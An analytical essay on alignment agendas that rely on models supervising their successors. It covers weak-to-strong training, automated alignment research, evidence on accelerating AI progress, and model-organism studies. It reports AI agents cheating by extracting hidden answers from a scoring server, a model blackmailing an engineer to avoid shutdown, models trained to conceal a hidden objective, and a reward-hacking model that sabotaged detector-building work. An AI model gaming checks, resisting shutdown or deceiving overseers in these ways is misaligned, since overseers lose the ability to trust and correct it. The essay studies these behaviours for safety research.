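Some alignment agendas use models to help align their own successors. People first check one model well enough to trust it. That model then helps them supervise, test or study a somewhat stronger one, which does the same for its own successor once it has passed its checks. If every step works, people could oversee systems far too capable for them to check unaided.

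The agendas differ in how they use the trusted model. In weak-to-strong generalization, it provides the labels used to train the stronger model. In scalable oversight, it helps a person judge the stronger model's answers, for example by pointing out a gap in a long proof. In automated alignment research, it designs and runs the experiments. All three depend on capabilities improving gradually, because the trusted model has to be close enough in ability to its successor to be useful, and people need time to check the successor before they rely on it.

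### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Nobody can yet run the experiment that matters most here, in which people supervise a model much more capable than they are. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the people with a small model. Later researchers adopted their procedure, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) breaks into three steps:

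1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, mistakes included, and fine-tune a large model on those labels. This is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, or what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

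PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it matched the ceiling model despite the supervisor's mistakes.

A student can outperform its teacher because pretraining has already taught it most of what the task requires, and it mainly uses the teacher's labels to learn which of its abilities to apply. But it can also learn to copy the teacher's mistakes. To discourage this, Burns and colleagues added a loss term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, which improved results on most of their 22 language datasets. In their best-known result, a teacher about as capable as GPT-2 trained GPT-4 to nearly the level of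 GPT-3.5.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong student model outperforms its weak teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. It also finds that the teacher's quality is one of the main limits on the student, and that too much training on the teacher's labels makes the student overfit to them. The first result is awkward for alignment because an overseer who sees a strong model disagree with a trusted model cannot easily tell whether it has corrected a mistake or ignored what its developers wanted.

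The method works less well when the gap between the models is wide. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) tested this with image recognition, using the 2012 network AlexNet as the supervisor and varying how long it had trained. The PGR was high when the supervisor scored close to the student's ceiling, and fell steadily as the supervisor got worse. With a wider gap, the student therefore recovers a smaller share of a larger distance. For example, a student with a gap of 20 points and a PGR of 0.6 ends up 8 points short of its ceiling, while one with a gap of 40 points and a PGR of 0.3 ends up 28 points short.

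Researchers can calculate a PGR only when they have the correct answers, which they need to train the ceiling model. They would not have those answers for a model that surpassed every human expert. A high PGR in the laboratory is evidence about such a model only if the gap between it and its human supervisors resembles the gap between the weak and strong models in the experiment.

### Claude agents as alignment researchers

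In 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) used nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to look for better ways of training a strong model on a weak model's labels. Each agent could form hypotheses, train models and analyse the results in its own sandbox. The agents shared findings on a forum and sent their predictions to a server, which returned the performance gap recovered (PGR).

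The weak teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the strong student was a Qwen model with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They used 800 agent-hours, compared with roughly 112 hours for the two researchers if they worked eight-hour days, but Anthropic put the cost at only about $18,000.

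The agents did better when people gave each one a different, loosely described direction. Without this, most soon converged on a few ideas, such as having the student train on its own predictions. More detailed guidance hurt in earlier trials, where agents that had to follow a fixed research workflow did worse than agents free to run a small test first and abandon a bad idea.

The agents achieved several of their successes by cheating. On a mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it did not need the weak teacher. On a coding task, agents ran the code to see if it worked. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the PGR rose. The researchers had tried to make the tasks hard to cheat on, but none of them had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment,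 the agents found new ones.

The researchers therefore tried two of the agents' methods on tasks the agents had not used to develop them. The best method worked on both mathematics and coding. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, where the strong model's initial guesses were too poor for the method to build on.

A test at production scale was less encouraging. One method, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the original task, estimated when the weak teacher was likely to be wrong and corrected its labels. Wen and colleagues applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training systems, and the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they didn't draw out enough of the model's knowledge, and they had tried only one simple way to do so. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the earlier score of 0.97 means the problem is nearly solved.

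OpenAI's figures suggest that agents are still much better at some research tasks than others. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, between March and October the share of research tasks that its agents could complete alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models. Agents can take over a lot of work at these success rates, but someone has to check it to find the failures.

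### Plausible work that nobody has checked

A laboratory that hands alignment research to models could end up with many convincing results and no good reason to believe them. Training rewards models for work that scores well, and a safety argument can score well because it is sound or because its flaw is hard to see. A misaligned model might even introduce the flaw deliberately. The cheating in Wen and colleagues' experiment happened on a task that its designers understood thoroughly, with a numerical score and hidden answers. Most alignment questions, such as whether a model would stay honest when nobody is watching, have neither.

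The reply is that checking research is easier than producing it. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than coming up with those ideas would have taken. They also caught the agents' cheating, and recommend testing every idea on data the agents have never seen. They expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that people struggle to verify, so they suggest training the agents to keep their work understandable. If agents found a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision, developers could use it to train models on the questions that have no score.

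This reply is convincing for research with a measurable outcome, but it risks being circular for other research, because people would need to trust a solution to weak-to-strong supervision before using it to decide what else to trust. Models also can't yet reliably replace human checkers. Li and colleagues found that their jury of models accepted unsound analyses of security flaws.

Checking also becomes a bottleneck as the number of agents grows. Suppose a person needs one hour to check what an agent produces in 20 hours. The 800 agent-hours in Anthropic's experiment would take one person a 40-hour working week to check. A thousand agents working at the same rate for five days would produce about 89,000 agent-hours of research, which would take one person more than two years to check. The laboratory could hire more checkers, delegate some of the checking to trusted models, or wait. Whether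 it can wait depends on how soon the next model arrives.

### Fast progress and sudden jumps

Rapid progress and discontinuous progress cause different parts of the plan to fail, though people often treat them as the same threat. Suppose, using invented figures, that a trusted model can usefully supervise a successor that handles tasks up to twice as long as its own, and that people need three months to check each new model.

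| Kind of progress | Time between generations | Growth in task length per generation | What happens to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and smooth | 7 months | 2 times | Supervision works, and people finish their checks |
| Fast and smooth | 2 months | 2 times | Supervision works, but the next model arrives before people finish checking this one |
| A jump | 7 months | 8 times | People have time, but the trusted model cannot judge its successor's work |

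A developer facing fast, smooth progress might check only every second generation. That would allow four months for each check, but the successor would then handle tasks four times as long as the trusted model's, which is too wide a gap for the trusted model to supervise. The developer could also use AI to speed up the checks. This works if models accelerate safety research as much as they accelerate everything else. Google DeepMind's continuity argument relies on the same unlisted assumption.

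Extra time alone does not help with a jump in capability, because the trusted model will be no more capable six months later. The developer would need intermediate models, perhaps smaller ones trained by the new method or copies saved partway through the training run. If the jump came from an entirely different kind of system, as Byrnes forecasts, the closest trusted model would be a language model with a different design, and intermediate versions might not exist.

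Smaller steps carry risk as well, because they require more handovers. If each handover has a 2% chance of passing on an unnoticed flaw, the chance that at least one of ten handovers does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Later checks may catch some of these flaws, but the trusted model running those checks may have inherited them.

### How far models move during one study

The seven-month doubling time for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete comes from evidence gathered before December 2025. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), scores for Anthropic's models on an index of many benchmarks have since October 2025 risen 1.9 times as fast as before. If task length has sped up by the same factor, the current doubling time is

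7 months / 1.9 ≈ 3.7 months

During a safety study that takes six months from first experiment to usable tool, task length would grow by a factor of 2^(6/7), or 1.8, at the old rate and 2^(6/3.7), or 3.1, at the new one. A supervision method that can handle a doubling of task length would be ready in time at the old rate but too late at the new one. This estimate is rough because it applies one company's index to an industry-wide measure of something slightly different.

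New models also finish training more often than public releases suggest. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. METR's assessment ran for eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, so the models it was assessing changed during that time. If models kept finishing at this rate, a six-month study would span about six of them.

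However, not all of these are new generations. The LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the internal models coincide with public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the current rate. They may be different versions of the same pretrained models. A developer could reasonably give such a version a short check and save the full check for a larger change.

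### Is Anthropic's progress accelerating?

METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computation and the use of AI. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the reason.

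The estimate depends on choices in the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot examine the basis for that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

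Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the findings as a sign that AI systems could be fully automating their own development within about a year, though he calls this a naive extrapolation. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

Other readers think METR may have measured a change that had already happened elsewhere. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training reasoning models, and that Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. The industry as a whole did not speed up twice. Anthropic might have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. Epoch AI, whose public index was the model for Anthropic's, found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of the four measures it studied. The exception was a coding test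 that allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools.

dprkay suggests a mixture, with a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models and a trend about 1.6 times as steep after that. The public data fit this quite well, but they are too sparse to rule out the alternatives.

Forecasts depend heavily on what caused the acceleration. A change in training method could increase the rate of progress once, after which it would stay at the new level. If AI assistance is the cause, better models should speed up progress further. Under either explanation, a safety team planning its next study has less time than it had in 2024.

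### Why OpenAI's loss fell so much faster than its index rose

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models on a part of its own codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

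In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

A sevenfold speed-up in loss can come with a much smaller speed-up in how fast models become useful. OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. That is only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for leading models since late 2024.

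Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation from METR for this mismatch. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens, which pretraining loss does not capture. A model could then be far better at predicting the next token without improving as much at using a long chain of thought. METR reviewed the note containing this hypothesis less thoroughly than its usual research.

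The sudden fall in loss also has ordinary explanations. OpenAI credits it mostly to long-term investment in research and computation and less to automation, although AI has contributed to the design of its latest models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep slope reflects catching up and should not last.

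In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of OpenAI's progress in those years must have come from later training. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

The catching-up explanation is plausible, but it is not very reassuring for anyone who relies on gradual gains. If a company can apply two years of research to its models in a few months, safety researchers face something close to a jump in capabilities, even though each discovery was small.

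### Evidence against a general speed-up

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not accelerated significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and investment. In late November, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. He may have been describing newer work, or using a looser standard than the report.

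In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks exaggerate progress. Benchmark designers choose tasks that a computer can grade, and real work is messier. Between June and October, the length of the research tasks that OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than popular forecasts had implied. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find fast progress but warn that it is getting harder to measure.

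If Naam is right, developers have more time than the indices suggest. But the same gap between tidy and messy tasks is a problem for automated alignment research. The acceleration METR found was on well-specified tasks, and much of alignment research is not well specified. Models could therefore speed up the engineering that makes their successors more capable while contributing much less to making them safe. Pachocki similarly thinks AI will help considerably with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to keep up with the acceleration possible in pretraining.

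### Sudden abilities on a smooth curve

The clearest jump between models in the 2026 evidence is in hacking. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. This was the largest change the test could record. However, the test had no active defenders, OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, so the result does not show that Astra could break into a well-defended company's network.

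Astra's general ability rose much less. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 points on Epoch's index and Sol 162. At 14 points a year, that difference is about three and a half months of progress. A small general improvement can have a large effect on intrusions because an intrusion succeeds only if every step does, just as some tests give credit for an answer only when every token is right.

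OpenAI had a similar experience in mathematics. It had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and when it upgraded to the model with a loss of 0.76, the model began solving them one after another. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

This pattern only partly fits the plan to use each generation to align the next. Sol would have been a natural choice of trusted model for supervising Astra, and on most tasks the gap between them was narrow. In hacking, however, Sol would have been watching for attacks that it could not have carried out. It might still have been useful, since recognising an attack is often easier than inventing one. But a developer would have had to test this separately for each dangerous skill, because an average across benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

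The evidence supports fast and fairly smooth progress in general ability, with abrupt changes in particular skills. Lack of time is therefore a more immediate threat to these agendas than a jump in general ability. The case for such a jump is weaker, though OpenAI's loss curve shows how one might happen.

### Making gains gradual by rule

Developers can choose how much time to leave between generations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it.

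In November, Amodei followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz describes it in *AI #197* as a five-part vision for AI legislation. Amodei proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Alignment agendas usually assume there will be time between generations, and this rule would guarantee some.

The proposed wait is about as long as METR's assessment of Anthropic, so it would give outside evaluators time for one serious investigation, but not for a six-month study. It also targets self-accelerating progress, since a model cannot speed up its successor's arrival until it can work on that successor. However, a wait does not narrow the gap between two models, so it protects against fast progress much better than against jumps.

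The rule's effect would depend heavily on how it defined "much stronger". If the threshold were high, a developer could make a series of smaller improvements, none of which triggered the wait. The rule would also have to specify whether the new model could do safety research during the wait. Allowing this would give researchers their best assistant when they most needed one, but they would be relying on a model they had not finished checking.

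Pachocki proposes a limit based on safety progress instead of a fixed number of days. Developers would agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss until they reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He expects new transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at OpenAI's old rate of improvement and less than five months at its recent one. Under this limit, a slow safety project would delay the next model, whereas under Amodei's rule the wait would end whether or not the project had succeeded.

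Pretraining loss is an imperfect basis for such a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but pointed out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. A developer could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable through later training, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Companies also test their models on different text, so a loss of 0.70 at one may not mean the same at another. Nobody knows which abilities will appear at which loss, so companies would have to set the limit without knowing which abilities it would prevent.

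## Experiments on current models as evidence about AGI

To study how an AGI might deceive its developers without waiting for one to do so, researchers can produce the behaviour in a current model. Some experiments provoke a flaw by putting an ordinary model in a situation where misbehaviour would help it achieve a goal. In one Anthropic test, for example, a model could blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. Other experiments plant a flaw through training. Alignment researchers call the resulting model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed to study disease.

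Biologists learn about people from mice because the two species share most of their organs and genes. The precursor assumption is that current models similarly resemble AGI closely enough for experiments on them to be evidence about it. How close the resemblance must be depends on what the experiment is meant to show.

### A model with a hidden objective

In March 2025, Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes a game in which researchers planted a flaw in a model, a secret aim, and four teams tried to find it. The aim was to do whatever the model believed would score highly with reward models, which are programs that grade answers during training.

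The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases. The model also began to act on the other five, which it had only read about, so it had learned a general aim in addition to the 47 trained behaviors. Finally, they trained it to conceal this aim.

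The four teams had three days to find the model's objective and did not know what it was. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found it, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to elicit it. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not find it.

Outsiders would struggle to find this flaw by reading the model's answers, because the biases are fictional and nobody has a reason to find chocolate in an answer suspicious. Asking the model doesn't help either. In a baseline test in *Split Personality Training* (2026), an open-source copy of the model admitted to exploiting its graders 0% of the time.

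A single game cannot show how much the outcome depends on how researchers planted the flaw. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) varied the method. The researchers planted 14 flaws, including flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties, in copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Some copies learned their flaw from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers also trained the models not to confess, using two methods, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its flaw, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

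The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with only ordinary chat, and in 58% with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied passages for the target to continue. Most of the improvement came from models that had learned their flaw from documents. The investigator succeeded on those more than 80% of the time, even after the stronger of the two kinds of training against confession. The improvement largely disappeared on models that had learned their flaw from conversations and had the same training against confession.

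All these models had the same architecture and set of flaws. If the training recipe alone can determine whether an auditing tool works, a tool's success on a model organism is weak evidence that it would work on an AGI whose flaw arose unintentionally.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools that turned up useful evidence on their own often failed to help the investigator. The investigator sometimes used them too little, mistook noise for a signal, or did not turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A more capable investigator might do better, so the success rates depend on the investigator as well as the target.

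### Misalignment that the researchers did not plant

The origin of a flaw is less of a problem when the flaw emerges by itself. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported such a case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program early so that its tests appear to pass. They then applied reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones where these cheats would work.

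The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also became misaligned in ways they had not trained. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding malicious aims from its developers in about half of its responses. When they asked it to help build a detector for this sort of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, and its detectors were on average 65% as effective as those of an ordinary model.

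Safety training on ordinary chats made the model behave well in chats, but much of the misalignment remained when it worked as an agent. Adding a line to the training prompt telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

This fits the account of models as learned characters, in which cheating against the developers' wishes is evidence of a bad character but cheating with permission is not. The same account also explains why fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model malicious.

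The study is more realistic than the auditing game but still partly artificial, because the researchers taught the model how to cheat and chose tasks that were easy to cheat on. The result that matters most for AGI is that the model also sabotaged their work, which they had not taught it to do.

### What AGI would have to share with current models

| Finding | What must be true of AGI for the finding to matter |
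|---|---|
| Teams with access to weights and training data can find a hidden objective | The objective leaves traces that people recognise, and the AGI is not much better at hiding them than a model with some training in concealment |
| Cheating in training can lead to sabotage elsewhere | Its developers reward it in ways that it can exploit, and it generalises from cheating to other misconduct |
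| Permission to cheat prevents most of the spread | It understands permission, and treats permitted cheating as different in kind from forbidden cheating |

Applying the auditing game's result to AGI assumes that an AGI would be a fairly weak opponent. The model in the game refused to confess because it had been trained to refuse, and it did nothing more sophisticated to avoid discovery. An AGI might know how auditors work and prepare for them. The result is therefore better evidence about which kinds of access help an auditor than about how often audits of an AGI would succeed.

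The study of reward hacking depends less on how AGI is developed. Any system that learns from rewards will probably encounter some that its developers specified badly. Whether cheating would spread to other behaviour is much less certain, because the link between cheating and malice may come from human writing. The remedy depends even more on human writing, since it works through the meaning of a sentence.

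### Ruthenis's denial

Thane Ruthenis thinks that results like these have very little bearing on AGI. His 2023 post *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* distinguishes two kinds of system that people call AI. The first is whatever current training methods produce, and the second is a system that can model the world and steer it towards its goals as people do, but with far more processing power and different values. The classic warnings are about the second kind, and Ruthenis argues that nobody has shown that current methods can produce it. If they can't, studying language models would reveal very little about how to align AGI.

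Ruthenis also argues that language models are safe for the same reason they are limited. In his view, a system that cannot plot in pursuit of its goals also cannot found new sciences, so any change that removes this limit will also make the system unsafe.

Ruthenis describes how this could happen without anyone noticing. A researcher correctly concludes that language models are safe, then slightly changes the architecture to overcome some limitation. The change invalidates a premise of that conclusion, but the researcher still thinks of the system as a language model with a small tweak and does not reconsider. This scenario is a useful warning even for people who reject the rest of the argument. GPT-6 Astra's reported recurrent depth is the sort of change Ruthenis had in mind, and outsiders first heard about it from a leak.

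Ruthenis's argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. He predicted that language models would remain safe at a thousand times the scale and would not make great scientific discoveries on their own. Since then, OpenAI's models have started to solve open problems in mathematics one after another, and MacDiarmid and colleagues' model hid its aims and sabotaged research. If danger and capability arrive together, as he holds, models that show some of both should be at least partly relevant to AGI. He could reply that he worries about plans formed entirely inside a network, while current models still do their long planning mostly in text. But Astra's results without written reasoning suggest that this gap is also narrowing.

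### How much evidence is "nearly none"?

One commenter on the post accepted that ordinary chatbots' good behaviour is little evidence about more powerful systems, but thought careful experiments on model organisms could provide much more. Ruthenis conceded that the title might be exaggerated and that current systems provide some data about how training pressures work.

Bayesian updating shows why the type of experiment matters. The new odds that AGI will scheme are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the experiment's result if AGI will scheme, divided by the probability of that result if it won't.

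Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives even odds that an AGI would scheme against its developers, and then a current chatbot passes a test for sabotage. A weak model might well pass even if its distant successors would scheme, so let the chance of a pass be 90% if AGI will scheme and 95% if it won't. The pass lowers the odds of scheming from 1 to 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95. The probability falls only from 50% to about 49%, so Ruthenis is nearly right about this kind of evidence.

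Suppose an experiment finds that training with flawed rewards produces sabotage. If AGI's developers will use similar training, this result might be three times as likely in a world where AGI schemes as in one where it doesn't. The odds of scheming would then rise from 1 to 3, and the probability from 50% to 75%. The experiment is stronger evidence than the chatbot's pass because it tests a process that might also operate in AGI, while the pass mostly reflects what the chatbot is like today. If AGI learned in an entirely different way, the likelihood ratio would move back towards 1, and the experiment would provide almost no evidence about AGI.

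The comments include two opposing analogies on this point. One commenter imagined people who fear an alien invasion and capture an animal from the aliens' planet that is as clever as a chimpanzee. If they could train it to follow instructions and summarise novels, they would learn something about how hard it is to shape alien minds. Ruthenis answered with a tribe that adopts a puppy from a nearby advanced city. The puppy grows up loyal, but the city still plans to wipe out the tribe and take its land.

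Experiments on current models are better evidence about AGI if both acquire their motives in similar ways. The dispute is mostly about whether they will, and researchers can investigate that by varying how they train a system and seeing what changes.

### Do theories of unbuilt systems have better evidence?

Some critics replied that Ruthenis's position has even less evidence behind it, because researchers can test language models, while the classic theories describe agents that nobody has built and perhaps nobody will. One commenter asked when such speculation deserves attention at all.

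Ruthenis answered that the theories generalise from people, the only general intelligences anyone has observed. People plot and deceive, more intelligent people do it better, and groups with slightly different values have often tried to destroy each other. The commenter pointed out that human behaviour also supports a much more optimistic generalisation, since people mostly don't destroy the world and tend to care about one another. To choose between the two generalisations, someone has to identify a mechanism that people and future AI share. For example, an electronic circuit can simulate a spring because similar equations govern both.

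This reply is fair, and it also applies to research on language models. A finding about a current model is evidence about AGI only if the same mechanism operates in both. With model organisms, researchers can look for the mechanism by changing one part of the training at a time, which they cannot do with human history.

Good behaviour in current models is not reassuring, even though the theories that predicted catastrophe are weak. Another commenter argued that these theories also predict roughly the level of alignment seen so far. On this view, the danger comes when an AI pursues a complex goal in situations its developers cannot simulate well, and is capable enough for a mistake to be catastrophic. No system in 2023 met all these conditions, so good behaviour in those systems was not evidence against the theories.

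Ruthenis concluded that the two sides had about equally little evidence, and that developers should have to prove a new system safe before testing it. His critic thought this standard far too high, despite putting the chance of a huge catastrophe on the current course at 5% to 15%. By then they disagreed more about who should bear the burden of proof than about what the evidence showed.

### What would transfer to a different kind of AGI

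Much of today's alignment research could still help even if AGI is very different from a language model. Such a system might, for example, keep most of its knowledge in a growing memory, or learn to pursue goals before it learned much about the world. The case for expecting today's research to help is strongest if the system is at least as capable as current language models but not vastly superhuman, and if its developers can train it to do particular things.

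Some research would transfer directly to AGI. Behavioural tests that give a system a tempting opportunity and record what it does would need little or no change. Neither would automated auditors that hold long conversations with a system, provided the system can use language. Parts of interpretability and methods of training models to admit their mistakes might also transfer. Researchers could repeat most experiments with model organisms, because they would know which questions to ask and which comparisons to make. AI coding assistants could do much of the work.

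Language models could also matter indirectly, because they will probably do much of the work of building whatever succeeds them. A scheming language model could sabotage its successor's safety training or pass on its own goals, while a trustworthy one could monitor the successor and help people understand it.

An assistant helping to make a successor safe would need to have no bad intentions, try hard at work that nobody can easily check, and admit when it had failed. Anthropic's automated researchers extracted answers from a scoring server when they could, which suggests that developers can't yet assume an assistant will behave this way. Better-aligned language models would also be more useful to people who wanted to build the successor quickly with little regard for safety.

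The main objection to applying results from current models directly to AGI is that a different system may generalise differently. A test that detects flattery in language models might measure something else in the new system. A flaw planted by the usual methods might also be quite unlike the one the system would develop by itself. Such failures are less likely if different AIs learn similar concepts, though AIs with similar concepts could still have different motives.

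### Repeating the reward-hacking study without pretraining

Researchers could try to repeat MacDiarmid and colleagues' study on an agent that runs a simulated warehouse. The agent starts from random weights, learns only by reinforcement, and is never trained on text. Its reward is the number of parcels that a scanner records as delivered.

1. They give the agent a way to cheat. The scanner counts a parcel again each time the agent passes it through, so one parcel can earn the reward for ten. This step hardly changes, because a reward of almost any kind can have such a flaw.
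2. They make sure that the agent discovers the cheat. Anthropic's researchers could describe cheats to their model in words, but this agent cannot read. The researchers instead start some training runs with a delivered parcel lying beside the scanner, so that the agent soon passes it through again by accident.
3. They train one group of agents with the flawed scanner and a control group with a scanner that counts each parcel only once. This step carries over unchanged.
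4. They test whether the cheating has spread. They cannot ask the agent about its goals, so they have to find misconduct that makes sense in a warehouse. They might add a camera that supervisors use to watch the agent and see whether it blocks the lens. The camera must have no effect on the agent's reward, because otherwise blocking it could be just another way to score.
5. They try the remedy. A sentence giving permission to cheat would mean nothing to the agent. The researchers could switch on a lamp throughout training and leave it off in the tests, but a lamp means only what training makes it mean. The agent might learn to cheat when the lamp is on, without any idea that the lamp makes cheating acceptable.

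As an invented example, suppose the agents trained with the flawed scanner block the camera in 30 of 200 trials (15%) and the control group does so in 4 of 200 (2%). Training with the flawed scanner would account for the difference of about 13 percentage points. Cheating would then have spread in a system that was not pretrained on human text, plausibly because the agent had learned a general habit of interfering with devices that record what it does. Anthropic's finding would then be relevant to many more kinds of AGI.

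If both groups blocked the camera equally often, the explanation based on human writing would look stronger. Under this explanation, language models generalise from cheating to sabotage because people write about cheats and saboteurs as the same sort of person. An AGI that had not learned from such writing might not generalise this way. It could still be dangerous for other reasons, which researchers would have to look for.

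Both outcomes would be informative, although neither could be inferred from the original result. Most of the design would still work without pretraining, but researchers would have to establish the findings again, and the remedy would probably fail. They could run a small version of this experiment now, without waiting for a new route to AGI.

### Low risk from limited capability

Developers already rely on a modest form of the precursor assumption when they argue that a new model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company. The report bases this partly on experience with earlier models, which it takes to show that such misalignment is "unlikely". It also cites experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, from which it concludes only that the misalignment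 is "somewhat unlikely".

Anthropic therefore gives its deliberate experiments fairly modest weight, even when they concern its own language models. It also lists as a limitation of the analysis that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. The experiments would be even weaker evidence about a different kind of AGI.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

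The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made Jurkovic and colleagues think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

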